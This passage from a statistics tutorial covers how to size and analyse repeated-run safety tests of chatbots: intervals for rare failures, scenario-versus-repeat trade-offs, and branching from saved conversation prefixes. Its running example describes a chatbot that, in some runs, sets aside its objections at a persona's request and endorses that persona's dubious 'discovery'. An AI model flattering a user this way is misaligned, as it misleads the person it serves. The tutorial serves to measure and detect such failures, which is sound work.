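The bootstrap is a common alternative to formulas. Software draws 200 results at random from the developer's 200, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculates the share of failures. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the shares. This works well for many statistics, but it can only reuse results the test has already produced. If the test had no failures, every repeated sample also has none, and the reported range is 0% to 0%.

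| Method | 4 failures in 200 | 0 failures in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.1% to 3.9% | 0% to 0% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.5% to 4.0% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.8% to 5.0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.5% to 5.0% | 0% to 1.8% |

When a test contains no failures, the normal interval has zero width, which would mean that the chatbot certainly never fails. Developers most want to see this result and are least likely to question it. At a true failure rate of 1%, 13% of tests with 200 runs contain no failures. We can calculate how often each formula's interval contains the true rate by adding up the binomial probabilities of all the results for which it does. The normal interval contains the true rate in 86.5% of tests, the Wilson interval in 94.8% and the Clopper–Pearson interval in 98.4%.

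*Not the Same Protector* (2026) used Wilson intervals for this reason. The study ran one scenario 30 times with each chatbot under each condition, and some of the behaviours it looked for never occurred. In those cases the Wilson interval extends from 0 to 11.4%, whereas the normal approximation would have given an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval applies only to further runs of that scenario.

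### The argument over normal intervals

Normal intervals are common in language-model testing, and several guides recommend them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using them for small tests. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Many newer tests have only tens or hundreds of items because experts have to write them, and that may be too few for the approximation to be accurate.

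Bowyer and colleagues checked the intervals on simulated tests where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 success rates at random between 0 and 100%, and generated 200 artificial data sets for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 results. They counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 results, the normal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap also fell short. Wilson intervals came close to their stated coverage, as did Bayesian intervals, which start by assuming that all rates are equally likely. For the developer's 4 failures in 200, the Bayesian interval is 0.8% to 5.0%, the same as Wilson's after rounding.

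The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over all possible success rates, most of which are far from 0 or 100%, so it understates the problem for rare failures. The 86.5% calculated above is more relevant to them, even though it comes from a test twice as large.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that normal intervals are usually good enough when their assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute, no worse in large tests and much better in small ones. They decline to name a size above which the normal interval becomes safe. This is sensible for failure rates, because the interval's reliability depends more on the number of failures than on the number of runs. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, a test with 2,000 runs would produce 2 failures on average, the same as a test with 200 runs at 1%. Both tests have about a 13% chance of producing no failures, and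 the normal interval is about equally unreliable for both. The "few hundred datapoints" in the paper's full title is therefore not a safe threshold for counting rare events.

Later simulations support the case against normal and bootstrap intervals. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the normal interval's coverage was consistently below the 95% target, and the Clopper–Pearson interval's was almost always above it. The Wilson interval's coverage was mostly within 2.5 points of the target and never below 89%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested many methods on artificial data and on samples from real benchmarks. He recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and strongly advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 results.

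Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues, who recommend a Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same items that takes the pairing into account. In his simulations, the Bayesian method deteriorated beyond about 125 items, and an older formula by Bonett and Price had better coverage in the worst cases and ran much faster. This dispute doesn't affect the interval for a single failure rate.

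There is a good reason to use Clopper–Pearson for very rare failures, although Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide and generally prefer Wilson. Suppose the true rate is 0.085% and the developer makes 200 runs. The chance of at least one failure is 16%, and even a single failure puts the lower end of the Wilson interval at 0.088%, just above the true rate. Wilson's coverage at that rate is therefore only about 84%. Arawjo's artificial pass/fail data for single rates went no lower than 2%, so this problem could not have appeared at his sample sizes. The error makes the chatbot look worse than it is, which a safety team may be willing to accept. A developer who wants at least 95% coverage at every possible rate should use Clopper–Pearson, which is only slightly wider. For 4 failures in 200 runs, only the lower end changes noticeably, from 0.8% to 0.5%.

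### Estimating the rate to a chosen precision

An interval from 0.5% to 5.0% is enough to say that the failure is neither common nor extremely rare, but its upper end is nine times its lower end. To plan a more precise test, we can express the standard error as a fraction *r* of the rate itself, the relative standard error:

*r* = √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ) / *p*, so *n* = (1 − *p*)/(*p r*²).

Estimating a failure rate of 1% with a relative standard error of 25% requires 0.99/(0.01 × 0.0625), or about 1,600 runs. A test of that size would typically find about 16 failures, and the exact interval for 16 failures in 1,600 runs is 0.6% to 1.6%.

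Multiplying both sides of the formula by *p* gives the expected number of failures, *np* = (1 − *p*)/*r*², which is about 1/*r*² when the rate is small. A relative standard error of 50% therefore requires about 4 failures, one of 25% requires 16 and one of 10% requires 100, whether the rate is 1% or 0.01%. The developer's test, with 4 failures, has a relative standard error of about 50%. Halving that error would take about 800 runs, and reducing it to 10% would take about 4,900. Below a rate of about 0.1%, plain repetition takes so many runs that other methods are worth considering.

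The formula needs a guess at *p*, and a pilot study can give only a rough one. If the developer plans for 2% and the true rate is 0.5%, the 784 runs will produce about 4 failures instead of 16. Planning for the lower end of the pilot's interval is safer but requires more runs.

These numbers conflict with a more optimistic claim. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models about 90 risky prompts and repeated each prompt up to 100 times. He reports that estimates of the failure probability stabilise, with diminishing returns beyond about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. However, his curves average over many prompts, so 50 samples per prompt add up to thousands of answers. In the model he used for calibration, between 5% and 8% of answers failed.

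For a single prompt or scenario, 50 samples are not many. At a failure rate of 1%, there is a 61% chance that all 50 pass. The running estimate would then stay at zero and look stable, but the one-sided upper limit would be 5.8%. Broadwater also multiplies the estimated rate by the expected number of queries to predict how many incidents a company will see. After 50 passes, the prediction for 100,000 queries would be zero incidents, with an upper limit of 5,800.

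A running average flattens as samples accumulate, even when it is far from the true rate, because each new result counts for less. The 51st sample can shift it by at most 2 percentage points. A developer should therefore judge whether a test is large enough by the width of the interval, not by how flat the curve is.

### Why a few samples can seem sufficient

Recommendations to sample each prompt three or ten times often have a goal other than estimating a failure rate. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), for example, studied whether models refuse harmful requests consistently. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each received 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five seeds per temperature, producing 70,080 answers. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different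 labels in different runs.

For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen then treated the most common label among each request's 20 answers as correct and checked how often a smaller sample would have given the same label.

| Answers sampled | Agreement with the majority of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |

Agreement also depended on temperature. A single answer matched the majority of the five answers at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at 1.0. Larsen concludes that one sample is not enough and recommends at least three per prompt, with ten or more for deployment decisions.

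This is sensible advice for finding out what a model *usually* does with a request, which is much easier than finding out how often it does something unusual. Suppose a model refuses a request 95% of the time and complies 5% of the time. A single answer has a 95% chance of matching the majority label, "refuse", and the majority of three answers has a 99.3% chance. But three answers have only a 14% chance of including at least one compliance, and it would take 59 answers to raise that chance to 95%. Even if one of the three answers is a compliance, the majority vote is still "refuse".

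The majority label is almost useless to the developer. If a chatbot endorses the surveyor's discovery in one of 50 conversations, its majority label is "pass", and a single run matches that label 98% of the time. One run would therefore be an excellent test by Larsen's measure, even though it has only a 2% chance of revealing that the chatbot sometimes fails.

Having only 20 answers per request also limits the study's evidence on rare compliance. Larsen calculates that, where a model complied at least once, an attacker would typically need about two attempts to get a harmful answer. But 82% of requests with a 1% compliance rate would show no compliance in 20 answers and so be left out of this calculation, which means the estimate of two attempts describes requests that models often comply with.

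More runs can't remove errors made by the judge. In Larsen's data, some models at temperature 0 gave word-for-word identical answers with all five seeds, so any difference in the labels had to come from the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku, used as a judge, gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such sets of answers from Llama, but to 9 of 154 from Qwen 2.5 7B. If the developer's judge wrongly flags 1% of good conversations, 200 runs will produce about 2 false failures, and 20,000 runs about 200. The developer can remove most of these by reading the flagged conversations.

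### Telling two rates apart

When a developer compares a new version of a chatbot with the old one using independent draws, the variances of the two add up. With *n* runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between the observed rates is

SE = √( [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n* ).

The usual test calls a difference statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short half the time. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a bell curve has 80% of its area above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. Setting *p*₁ − *p*₂ = 2.80 SE and solving for *n* gives

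*n* = 7.85 · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For 2% against 1%, this is 7.85 × 0.0295/0.0001, or about 2,300 runs per version and 4,600 in total. A larger improvement takes fewer runs to detect, about 860 per version for 2% against 0.5%.

The developer's test is far smaller than this. With 200 runs of each version and true failure rates of 2% and 1%, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, has only about a 4% chance of finding a significant difference. Even 4 failures in the old version and none in the new one would not be significant at the usual 5% level, because if the two versions were equally prone to failure, all 4 failures would land on the same version about 12% of the time.

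*PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots adapt to a user's state, reports a real case of this kind. Human raters found 6 safety failures in 72 cases when the chatbots had additional guidance, which the paper calls orchestration, and 1 in 72 without it. The difference was 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +15.7. Fisher's test gave *p* = 0.116, the probability of a result at least this uneven if the guidance made no difference. The paper treats the result as a hypothesis for further work, which seems right because the interval includes both no effect and a serious one. If the true rates were the observed 8.3% and 1.4%, a test would need about 147 cases per group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. This test had about half that many, so its non-significant result is little evidence that the guidance is harmless.

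A developer who compares several versions needs even more runs, because each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. A simple correction for three comparisons divides the 5% error level by three, which raises the 1.96 in the calculation to 2.39. Telling a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate then takes about 3,100 runs per version instead of 2,300.

Even very large tests can fail to rank similar models. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After he corrected for comparing all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. He had only the total scores, and notes that comparing the models question by question might have separated more of them. His software library, also called evalci, calculates how many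 items are needed to detect a given difference. It can also simulate two models that tend to struggle with the same items, as two versions of one chatbot might both struggle with the surveyor.

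## Is it better to add scenarios or to repeat each one?

To estimate the average failure rate across users, running 200 scenarios once each is at least as informative as running 40 scenarios five times each, and usually more so. A developer who reruns the surveyor's conversation learns more about that scenario, but nothing about personas missing from the test set. Repeats still make sense when new scenarios are hard to produce, and they are the only way to learn the failure rate of one particular scenario.

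### Two sources of variance

Suppose a test has S scenarios with *m* runs each (S counts scenarios here and no longer stands for survival). A second test of the same size would give a different average for two reasons. Its scenarios would have other failure rates, and even the same scenarios would produce other runs. The two variances add up:

Var(average) = σ_b²/S + σ_w²/(S*m*)

The between-scenario variance, σ_b², is the variance of the true failure rates *p*(*s*) across the scenarios the developer might have written. The within-scenario variance, σ_w², is the average across those scenarios of *p*(*s*)(1 − *p*(*s*)), the variance of a single pass/fail result on scenario *s*. They correspond to Wang's data noise and prediction noise. Running each scenario more times reduces only the noise that σ_w² adds to the estimated failure rate, while adding scenarios reduces the noise from both.

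*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the success rates of test questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Answering each question twice instead of once removes a third of the variance of the average score, answering four times removes half, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds. Lowering the temperature to 0 can increase the variance that repeats can't remove. In a true/false version of the example, that variance would triple because every question would always pass or always fail.

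The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that lies between scenarios:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

ρ is 0 if all scenarios have the same failure rate, and 1 if each scenario either always fails or never does. For yes/no results, ρ also measures how much one failure raises the probability of another in the same scenario. If the average failure rate is *p̄*, a second run of a scenario that has just failed will fail with probability *p̄* + ρ(1 − *p̄*). With an average failure rate of 2% and ρ = 0.3, that probability is 31%.

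The average from S*m* correlated runs is as precise as one from

S*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent runs. This number is the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.3, the developer's 200 runs are worth 200/2.2, or about 91, and the standard error rises from 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points. If the developer pays for another 200 runs, it can raise the effective sample size to 108 by running the same 40 scenarios ten times each, or to 182 by writing 40 new ones. Even unlimited repeats of the original 40 would be worth only 133 independent runs.

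### The same four failures, two findings

The developer doesn't know ρ in advance and has to estimate it from the way the failures fall. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, a study of programming tests, use these estimates, where *p̂*(*s*) is the share of a scenario's runs that failed:

- σ_w² is the average of *p̂*(*s*)(1 − *p̂*(*s*)) × *m*/(*m* − 1);
- σ_b² is the variance of the *p̂*(*s*) minus σ_w²/*m*.

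The subtraction is necessary because the observed rates would differ between scenarios by chance even if the true rates were all equal. The table shows the results for the two patterns described at the start, in which either four scenarios fail once each or the surveyor's scenario fails four times out of five.

| | Four scenarios fail once | One scenario fails four times |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 2% | 2% |
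| Estimated ρ | 0 | 0.75 |
| Effective sample size | 200 | 50 |
| Standard error for a wider population of scenarios | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |
| Standard error for these 40 scenarios only | 1.0 point | 0.5 points |

If all the scenarios had the same failure rate, 4 failures would occur in a single scenario only about once in 320,000 tests. The developer can be confident that the surveyor's scenario has a higher failure rate than the others, and should read those 4 transcripts to look for what they have in common.

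The other pattern, 4 failures in four different scenarios, is much weaker evidence that the scenarios are alike. It would occur 88% of the time if all scenarios had the same failure rate, but also about 12% of the time if ρ were 0.3 and the scenario rates followed a Beta distribution. Estimating ρ as zero from 4 failures therefore doesn't justify treating the 200 runs as independent.

### A sample of scenarios or the whole list?

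The last two rows of the table apply to different questions. If the failure rate is meant to describe a wider population of scenarios, both terms of the variance count and the correction for ρ applies, because another sample of 40 might have contained no surveyor, or three. If only these 40 scenarios matter, for example because the developer runs the same list before every release, the variance is only σ_w²/(S*m*).

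The ordinary formula treats all 200 runs as independent, so it gives 1.0 percentage point in every case. When one scenario produces all the failures, that is half the correct value for the wider population and twice the correct value for the fixed list.

Zhou and colleagues found errors of the same size in real data. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with five runs for each of two prompts, and an automatic judge decided whether each program worked. Intervals calculated by pooling all the runs were typically about half as wide as they should have been for estimating performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the same 99. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were too small to count as real differences.

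The population reading should be the default, but it assumes that the scenarios are a random sample, which is true of few tests. The developer wrote its scenarios itself rather than drawing them at random from its customers. The wider population is therefore "scenarios that this developer would write", and no standard error accounts for the kinds of people it failed to imagine. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, since they used the newest problems from a website rather than a random selection.

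### Clustered errors and resampling by scenario

The developer can get a suitable standard error without estimating ρ at all. It calculates the failure rate of each scenario and treats the 40 rates as the data:

SE = √( Σ (*p̂*(*s*) − *p̂*)² / (S(S − 1)) ),

where *p̂* is the average. This is the clustered standard error for scenarios with equal numbers of runs. Miller gives a general version, which starts from the ordinary standard error and adds the products of the deviations for every pair of results in the same group. If two runs of a scenario tend to fail together, these products are positive on balance and the error grows.

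The difference is large when a test has many repeats. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents 64 times on each task in GAIA, which requires web searches and calculation. GPT-4o solved 22.7% of the 53 easiest tasks. The ordinary formula printed in the paper would give a 95% interval of ±1.4 percentage points, but the paper reports ±8.7 points, which matches a calculation from the 53 task averages.

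Miller found that standard errors on a reading test were up to three times as large when questions about the same passage were grouped together. Scenarios can also be related. If the developer had written ten variations on the surveyor, they would probably share his weaknesses, so all ten should count as one group. According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), testers should group results by whatever unit they selected independently. The post adds that the testing framework Inspect handles repeated answers correctly by averaging them for each question first.

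A bootstrap can also account for the grouping by drawing whole scenarios, each with all five of its runs, instead of single results. When four scenarios fail once each, the 95% interval is 0.5% to 4.0%. When the surveyor's scenario accounts for all four failures, the interval is 0% to 6%, because 36% of the repeated samples omit that scenario and a few include it three or more times.

Even 6% is too low in that case. The developer has seen one bad persona in 40, and the exact interval for that share is 0.06% to 13%. If every such persona fails in 80% of runs and the others never do, the average failure rate could be from 0.05% to 10.5%. Adjusting for clustering corrects the sample size but can't make up for having only one scenario with failures.

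### How many repeats are worth paying for

Scenarios cost more than runs if a person has to write and check them. Let *c*_s be the cost of a new scenario and *c*_r the cost of a run, so that the whole test costs S(*c*_s + *m* · *c*_r). For a fixed budget, more repeats mean fewer scenarios. The variance is lowest at

*m** = √( (*c*_s/*c*_r) × (σ_w²/σ_b²) ).

Zhou and colleagues use this formula for programming problems. The formula gives more repeats when scenarios are expensive and when runs of the same scenario differ a lot.

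Suppose that a new scenario costs $30 and a run costs $2, including the judge. With ρ = 0.3, σ_w²/σ_b² is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and *m** is √(15 × 2.33), or 5.9. The developer's existing test cost 40 × ($30 + $10), or $1,600. The same money would also have paid for these alternatives:

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 47 | 94 | 72 |
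| 5 | 40 | 200 | 91 |
| 6 | 38 | 228 | 91 |
| 10 | 32 | 320 | 86 |
| 20 | 22 | 440 | 66 |

Anything from five to ten runs works about equally well, so a rough guess at ρ is usually enough, but a guess at ρ or the costs that is far off can change the best number of runs considerably. If a language model can write an acceptable scenario for 50 cents, the formula gives less than one run, and the developer should run each scenario once. At $30 per scenario, it gives about two runs if ρ is 0.75 and about 15 if ρ is 0.06.

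With only one run per scenario, you can't estimate ρ. Zhou and colleagues consider estimating ρ the main reason to repeat at all, because on their problems even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem. In their data, such a pilot on half of the problems estimated ρ for the other half with an average error of about 0.1. This works for programs that fail often, but at a failure rate of 2%, a pilot of 40 scenarios with two runs each would produce between one and two failures on average, far too few to estimate ρ.

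Repeats are more valuable when the developer compares two versions of its chatbot on the same scenarios. A persona difficult for both versions affects both averages, so most of the between-scenario variance cancels out and run-to-run noise remains. In Wang's measurements on coding and mathematics questions, this noise was usually the larger source of error in such comparisons. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, pairing the results by problem reduced the standard error of the difference from 6 to 4 percentage points. Averaging over repeated answers as well reduced it to 1 or 2.

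If ρ is 0.3 for the developer's old version and the new version halves every scenario's failure rate, from 2% to 1% on average, the within-scenario variance of the difference is about 15 times the between-scenario variance. Each repeat now costs $4 because both versions have to run, and the best number of repeats rises from 6 to about 11.

### Measured correlations

Published values of ρ range from near 0 to near 1, depending on the task and on how often the model succeeds. The table lists results for tasks with a yes/no outcome.

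| Task | Design | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 99 problems, 5 runs per prompt, 14 models | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| GAIA, research tasks | 165 questions, 64 runs, 2 models | 0.30 to 0.77 |
| FRAMES, questions needing several documents | 50 questions, 64 runs, 8 models | 0.50 to 0.74 |
| Simulated phone calls | 213 scenarios, 5 runs, 4 voice agents | 0.27 to 0.47 |

The programming figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who set the temperature to 0.3 for all but two models. At that setting, about 80% of problems either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little variation between runs for repetition to average out. The GAIA and FRAMES figures come from Mustahsan and colleagues.

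The phone calls are the closest to the surveyor's conversation, because a language model plays the caller. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) simulated calls to an airline, a healthcare employer's personnel department and an IT help desk. A call counted as completed if the agent left the company's database in exactly the right state. The paper reports a ρ of 27% to 31% for task completion and says this is the range across models, but the detailed results show it is the range across the three kinds of call. Separate calculations for each voice agent gave 33% to 47%. At those values, each agent's 1,065 calls were worth about 370 to 460 independent ones.

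Bogavelli and colleagues also had a judge model score every call three times on other measures, such as conciseness and faithfulness to company policy. This let them separate the judge's inconsistency from differences between runs. The judge's inconsistency made up 5.5% to 37.5% of the variance, and differences between runs were the largest part on every measure. The developer judged each conversation only once, so σ_w² includes any inconsistency in its judge.

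Their argument for using fewer repeats applies only to a fixed list of scenarios. When they drew three of the five recorded runs at random, the completion rate typically stayed within a range about 3 percentage points wide, and they used three runs for their later experiments. That range leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. It also understates the random variation between runs, since it would shrink to zero if they drew all five. The full interval for one agent, GPT-Realtime-1.5, was about 9 points wide.

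They also found that a scenario that was hard for one agent was not always hard for another. This interaction accounted for 4% to 18% of the variance, which is a reason not to use a ρ estimated on a different chatbot. Using one from a study that didn't group its runs by scenario is worse. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 54% of the variance in its agents' scores came from repeating the same configuration. The remaining 46% isn't an intraclass correlation for scenarios, because the groups were 432 agent configurations.

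Some published values of ρ are too high because they came from few runs. On the easiest GAIA tasks, the estimate for GPT-4o fell from 0.65 with two runs per question to 0.56 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues call this regression to the mean, but their formula doesn't subtract σ_w²/*m*, and that omission alone would produce a fall of about this size. For the developer's four scattered failures, the uncorrected formula would give a ρ of 0.16 instead of 0.

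### Why these figures don't fit a rare failure

Most of these tasks succeed and fail often, so their correlations don't establish ρ for a failure that occurs in 2% of runs. Neither do other published correlations, such as SIM-VAIL's 0.75 across three repeats. Suppose a judge gives each run a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly the chatbot encourages the discovery, and ρ for this score is 0.3. If the developer counts the top 2% of scores as failures, and the differences between scenarios and between runs both follow bell curves, ρ for the yes/no result is only about 0.06. It would be 0.19 if the top half of scores counted as failures.

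The correlation falls because, when failures are rare, most differences between scenarios don't affect whether a run passes. A persona with a typical score of 30 and one with a typical score of 50 may be very different, but nearly all their runs pass. Even large relative differences in the failure rate then produce a small ρ. If the scenarios' failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 4%, some scenarios fail many times more often than others, yet ρ is only 0.007.

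The developer can't assume that ρ is small just because the failure is rare, since the failure may depend on something that only a few personas have. At an average failure rate of 2%, a ρ of 0.3 means that the scenarios' failure rates have a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points, almost four times the average. This happens only if a few scenarios fail often and most hardly ever do, as with the surveyor.

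Real results for rare outcomes are scarce. On the hardest GAIA tasks, which GPT-4o solved only 6.6% of the time, its ρ was 0.30, the lowest in the study. EVA-Bench also recorded whether calls ended properly. For three of the four agents, the variance was so small that one of the two outcomes must have been rare, at roughly 1% to 5%, and scenarios accounted for at most 2.1% of that variance. For the fourth agent, whose results varied much more, scenarios accounted for 15%. This fits the pattern, although an unfinished call is usually a technical fault and may depend less on the persona than an endorsement does.

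For the same reason, ρ is a poor measure of how consistent a model is. Mustahsan and colleagues argue that testers should trust a gain in accuracy only if ρ rises too. They take the rise in ρ on the hardest GAIA tasks, from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.63 for GPT-5, as a sign of greater consistency. But the variance between runs of the same question, calculated from their figures, more than doubled, from 0.04 to 0.09. GPT-4o's runs agreed mainly because they failed, and ρ rose because GPT-5 could solve some of the questions reliably and others not at all.

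### Choosing a plan

A developer who wants the average for a wider population should add new scenarios until they become expensive compared with runs. It should repeat at least some scenarios to see whether failures cluster, and calculate the interval from the failure rate of each scenario. If ρ is unknown, the developer can plan for 0.3 and check the result at 0.75 to see how much depends on the guess. With five runs per scenario, the effective sample size is 45% of the total number of runs when ρ is 0.3 and 25% when it is 0.75.

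Measuring each scenario's failure rate takes many repeats. After 4 failures in 5 runs, the exact interval for the surveyor's scenario is 28% to 99%. Twenty new runs with 16 failures would narrow it to 56% to 94%. Five runs without a failure prove little about a scenario. Reliably detecting a failure rate of 5% takes 59 runs per scenario, or 2,360 for the whole list.

Finding the worst scenario takes a wide search, then repeats of the scenarios that fail. Suppose one persona in 40 is like the surveyor and fails in 80% of runs, while the others never fail. With 200 runs, the developer has a 98% chance of seeing a failure if it tries 200 personas once each, but only a 64% chance if it tries 40 personas five times each. A single failure doesn't show whether the persona is dangerous or the run was unlucky, so the developer should run each failing scenario perhaps 20 more times. It should estimate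 the scenario's failure rate from those new runs alone, because it selected the scenario for having failed.

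## What do branches from a shared prefix show?

Branches show how likely a failure is once a conversation has reached a certain point. Each branch continues from the same saved conversation, the prefix, so branches differ only in what happens after it. A fresh run starts with the surveyor's first message, so fresh runs show how likely a failure is in the scenario as a whole.

To measure the risk after turn *t*, the developer saves a conversation at the end of that turn, generates K continuations up to turn 50 and counts how many contain a failure. The share that fail estimates the conditional failure probability:

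q(*t*) = Pr(the run fails by turn 50 | its history is H(*t*))

If the history already contains a failure, q(*t*) is 1. Given the shared history, the K branches are independent, so the ordinary intervals apply. If 12 of 20 branches fail, the exact interval is 36% to 81%.

The saved state has to include more than the visible messages. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) also save the internal state of both speakers, the data their tools have changed, and the random seed. Each branch then needs its own seed, just as each complete run does.

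### Finding the turn where the risk rose

Suppose one of the surveyor's runs failed at turn 31. The developer generates 20 branches from the end of every fifth turn. One branch fails from turn 5, one from turn 10, two from turn 15, three from turn 20, 12 from turn 25 and 14 from turn 30. The developer then does the same for turns 21, 22, 23 and 24 and finds 3, 4, 11 and 13 failures. The sharpest rise is at turn 23, where the surveyor asked the target model to leave its objections aside for the evening and it agreed. By the end of that turn, the endorsement that came at turn 31 was already more likely than not.

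The developer picked this transcript because it failed, so its curve has to climb from the scenario's failure rate to 100%. Over all runs, the failure probability has no tendency to rise or fall, because at any turn it equals the average of the values it could take after the next turn, weighted by how likely each one is. Only the shape of this transcript's climb is informative. A sudden jump points to a particular exchange, while a slow rise means that no single turn decided the outcome.

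With 20 branches per turn, many small jumps are noise. When the true probability is near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so two neighbouring turns have to differ by about 30 points to stand out. The jump from 4 failures to 11 is 35 points, but the developer noticed it only after looking at all the counts, so it should check the jump with new branches, perhaps 100 each from turns 22 and 23. It can also branch in the middle of turn 23, after the surveyor's message and before the reply. If most of those branches fail too, the surveyor's request had already raised the risk, whereas if few do, the model's agreement raised it.

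This search through ten sets of branches takes up to 6,100 turns, the same number as in 122 complete runs, and explains only one transcript.

### Forking tokens

The method comes from research on single texts. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for forking tokens, which are tokens where choosing another likely candidate leads to a very different outcome. They tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, as follows:

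1. The model writes one answer, the base path, and the software records the likeliest alternatives at every token.
2. At each position, the software inserts each sufficiently likely alternative in turn, and the model writes a batch of continuations from it.
3. A language model extracts the final answer from every continuation.
4. The software combines these answers into an outcome distribution for each position, giving more weight to the likelier alternatives.

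In one example, the model answered a question from HotpotQA, which tests the ability to combine several facts. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until token 34, when the distribution suddenly collapsed to the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were as minor as a punctuation mark.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted straight lines to segments of the curve to separate such jumps from noise. They counted a text as containing a fork if at least one break was more than nine times as probable as no break. They also calculated the chance that a base path "survives" without switching to a token that changes the outcome. The printed formula subtracts the product of the hazards from 1, which can't be right, because survival would then become more likely with every token.

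They weight each continuation by its own probability, but random sampling already produces likely continuations more often, so a developer who counts failures should give every branch the same weight.

Later work has looked for ways to find forks more reliably or with less computation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that selecting positions where the model is very uncertain about the next token often picks out harmless choices, such as "company" or "company's", so it tests the alternatives with actual continuations. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that the curve is mostly flat between a few sudden changes when there are many continuations, but that noise can look like a fork when there are few. Its method finds the likely changes and pools the data between them.

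Pooling the branches on each side of the jump would help the developer too. Before the jump, 14 of 120 branches failed (12%), and after it, 50 of 80 did (63%). These estimates are much steadier than those from 20 branches, though they probably exaggerate the jump a little because the developer chose where to split the branches to fit the data.

Evidence from single pairs of texts is weaker. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) presents three arithmetic problems in which two versions of a small model wrote the same text until they differed at one token, and only one version reached the correct answer. In each case the model's usual choice was an ordinary token such as a comma, a full stop or "The". The paper rightly calls these pairs illustrative, because one continuation from each choice can't show how often that choice leads to an error.

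*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) had a model resume its own saved answers from token 25 or token 200. Accuracy fell, especially from the later point, and the paper concludes that the model had committed to a line of reasoning. But commitment alone can't explain a lower average. If the saved answers are ordinary samples and the model resumes them with the same settings, the resumed answers are ordinary samples too, so their average accuracy must be the same. The fall suggests that the saved answers were better than average, or that something in the procedure differed.

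Other researchers use forks to improve answers. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) branches where the model is least confident and takes a majority vote. The vote is useful for arithmetic but would hide a rare failure.

### Why 20 branches are not 20 runs

All branches from a prefix share whatever happened in it. If the target model flattered the surveyor at turn 9, that flattery is in the history of all 20 branches from turn 40. The 20 branches give a good estimate of the risk after this history, but little information about how often the scenario produces such histories.

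Suppose the developer generates R independent prefixes and K branches from each. The variance of the estimated failure rate is

Var = (σ_b² + σ_w²/K)/R.

This is the variance formula for scenarios and repeats, with prefixes in place of scenarios. σ_b² is the variance of q(*t*) between prefixes, and σ_w² is the average of q(*t*)(1 − q(*t*)), the variance between branches of the same prefix. With a single prefix, adding branches does not reduce the contribution of σ_b².

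Branches can still save money, because the developer pays for the prefix only once. Suppose a prefix takes 40 turns and each branch takes 10 more. The developer's 200 complete runs took 10,000 turns, and any one of the plans below would fit within that total. ρ is now the correlation between branches of the same prefix.

| Branches per prefix | Prefixes | Total branches | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
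|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 166 | 332 | 316 | 255 | 184 |
| 3 | 142 | 426 | 387 | 266 | 164 |
| 5 | 111 | 555 | 463 | 252 | 132 |
| 10 | 71 | 710 | 490 | 192 | 87 |
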